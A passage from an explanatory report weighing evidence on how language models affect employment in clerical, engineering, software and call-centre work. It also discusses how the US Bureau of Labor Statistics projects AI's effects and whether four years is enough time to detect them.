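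The closest American evidence on accounting clerks and secretaries comes from a test that Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran to rule out remote work as an explanation for their results. They looked separately at occupations that are hard to do from home. Those more exposed to AI include bookkeeping clerks, office clerks, receptionists and bank tellers. Young people's employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones. The result pools many occupations, and clerical work had been shrinking for decades, so AI may have had little to do with the slower growth.

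In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation. The link was strongest for IT support and also appeared for office clerks, but not for accountants or teachers, whose jobs require years of education. Chatbots may have helped people enter office work without the usual experience, which would fit Autor and Thompson's theory that more people can do a job once a machine supplies some of the expertise. Alternatively, people who have just changed jobs may find chatbots especially useful. The earnings of users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, although people often change jobs because the new one pays better.

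### Engineers, drafters and software developers

There is much less evidence on engineers and drafters. The Danish survey covered neither, and the main American results group occupations by exposure without reporting these two separately. The number of drafting jobs has fallen since 2019, but the decline began long before ChatGPT.

Software developers are among the most exposed workers. In Denmark, they and marketing staff reported the largest gains from chatbots, but their earnings did not change measurably either. In the American data, the gap for young workers is almost the same when computer occupations are excluded, so trouble in the software industry cannot explain it.

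Developers have also had problems unrelated to AI. From 2022, a change in American tax law stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid it, which made developers more expensive to employ. After ChatGPT's release, base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, although the difference later narrowed. Beginners may not have become more valuable, since their average pay would also rise if firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid among them.

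### Call centres

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that the number of call centre workers worldwide was below its 2023 peak. The timing is consistent with an effect of language models, but it doesn't show how much of the fall, if any, they caused.

The call centre industry has kept growing in the Philippines, one of its major hubs, but companies may be moving the remaining calls to cheaper countries while the total shrinks. If so, this growth would not show that call centre workers there are safe from AI.

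The field study of customer support leaves the job prospects of beginners unclear. An assistant that helps beginners most could make them more valuable to employers, but it could also let a smaller team handle the same number of calls.

### How the US government allows for AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats AI like any other technology in its employment projections. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains that past data already reflect the effects of established tools, so the bureau's models carry those trends forward. For a new tool, analysts study the occupations it might affect and change a projection only if the evidence gives a clear idea of the effect on jobs.

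In the early 2000s, digital cameras were clearly replacing film, so the bureau projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. Their number actually fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. The bureau did not lower its projection for truck drivers to account for self-driving trucks, because safety rules and public concern seemed likely to delay them. The number of truck drivers grew from 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. The bureau was right about the direction both times, but it foresaw only about a third of the loss in photographic processing jobs.

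Machovec and colleagues give several reasons for expecting AI's effects to be gradual. Employers need time to work out how to use a new tool, regulation and cost slow it down, and past displacement has usually taken longer than technologists expected. A tool can also change the tasks in a job without removing the job, as smartphones did. These are some of the resulting projections, based on what the bureau knew in June 2024:

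| Occupation | Projected change in jobs, 2023–33 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% | Demand for software outweighs faster programming |
| Personal financial advisers | +17.1% | Older clients prefer advice from a person |
| Lawyers | +5.2% | Lawyers must check AI's work, and demand stays strong |
| All occupations | +4.0% | |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | AI speeds up document review |
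| Insurance claims adjusters | −4.4% | AI estimates damage from photographs |
| Car damage appraisers | −9.2% | The same software |

The reasoning separates tasks from jobs and considers demand, both of which the bureau's 1980s projections for typists did badly. But the expectation of gradual change is largely an assumption. Machovec and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not designed for extremely rapid technological change. Anthropic adds that the government's occupational forecasts have usually got the direction right but have been little better than a straight line drawn through past figures. The projections show what would happen if AI spread at the pace of earlier technologies, so they are not evidence that it will.

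### Is four years long enough?

In 1986, four years after AutoCAD went on sale, the measured decline in drafters had not begun. Most of the fall in the number of full-time accounting clerks seems to have come more than twenty years after VisiCalc. Stable employment four years after ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that an occupation is safe.

A real change in employment can stay hidden for years. Suppose 2.5 percent of an occupation's workers retire each year and employers replace them all. If employers then cut hiring by a fifth, the occupation shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, or 2 percent after four years. Surveys could easily miss a decline that small, given how much the household survey's count of drafters fluctuates from year to year.

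A cut in hiring shows up much sooner among young workers. Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared has since left that age group, so employment in that group depends almost entirely on recent hiring. The payroll findings are therefore worth taking seriously even though total employment has barely changed, but they are also sensitive to anything else that affects hiring.

Data from the next few years should help show which explanation is right. If high interest rates or general caution caused the gap, it should narrow once firms start hiring freely again. If AI caused it, the gap should persist through a recovery and grow fastest at the firms that use AI most. The Danish data up to 2024 do not show faster growth at those firms. Any effect of AI might also spread to workers in their thirties as the tools take over tasks that need more experience.

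Counting years from a tool's release may also make language models look slower than they are. Many drafting offices still had no CAD twenty years after the first commercial systems, but by late 2024 about two thirds of Danish workers in exposed occupations had an employer that encouraged or allowed chatbots. Four years of language models may therefore be comparable to a much longer period of CAD. But for most of those four years firms were using chatbots that answered questions, and they have had far less time to reorganise work around agents.
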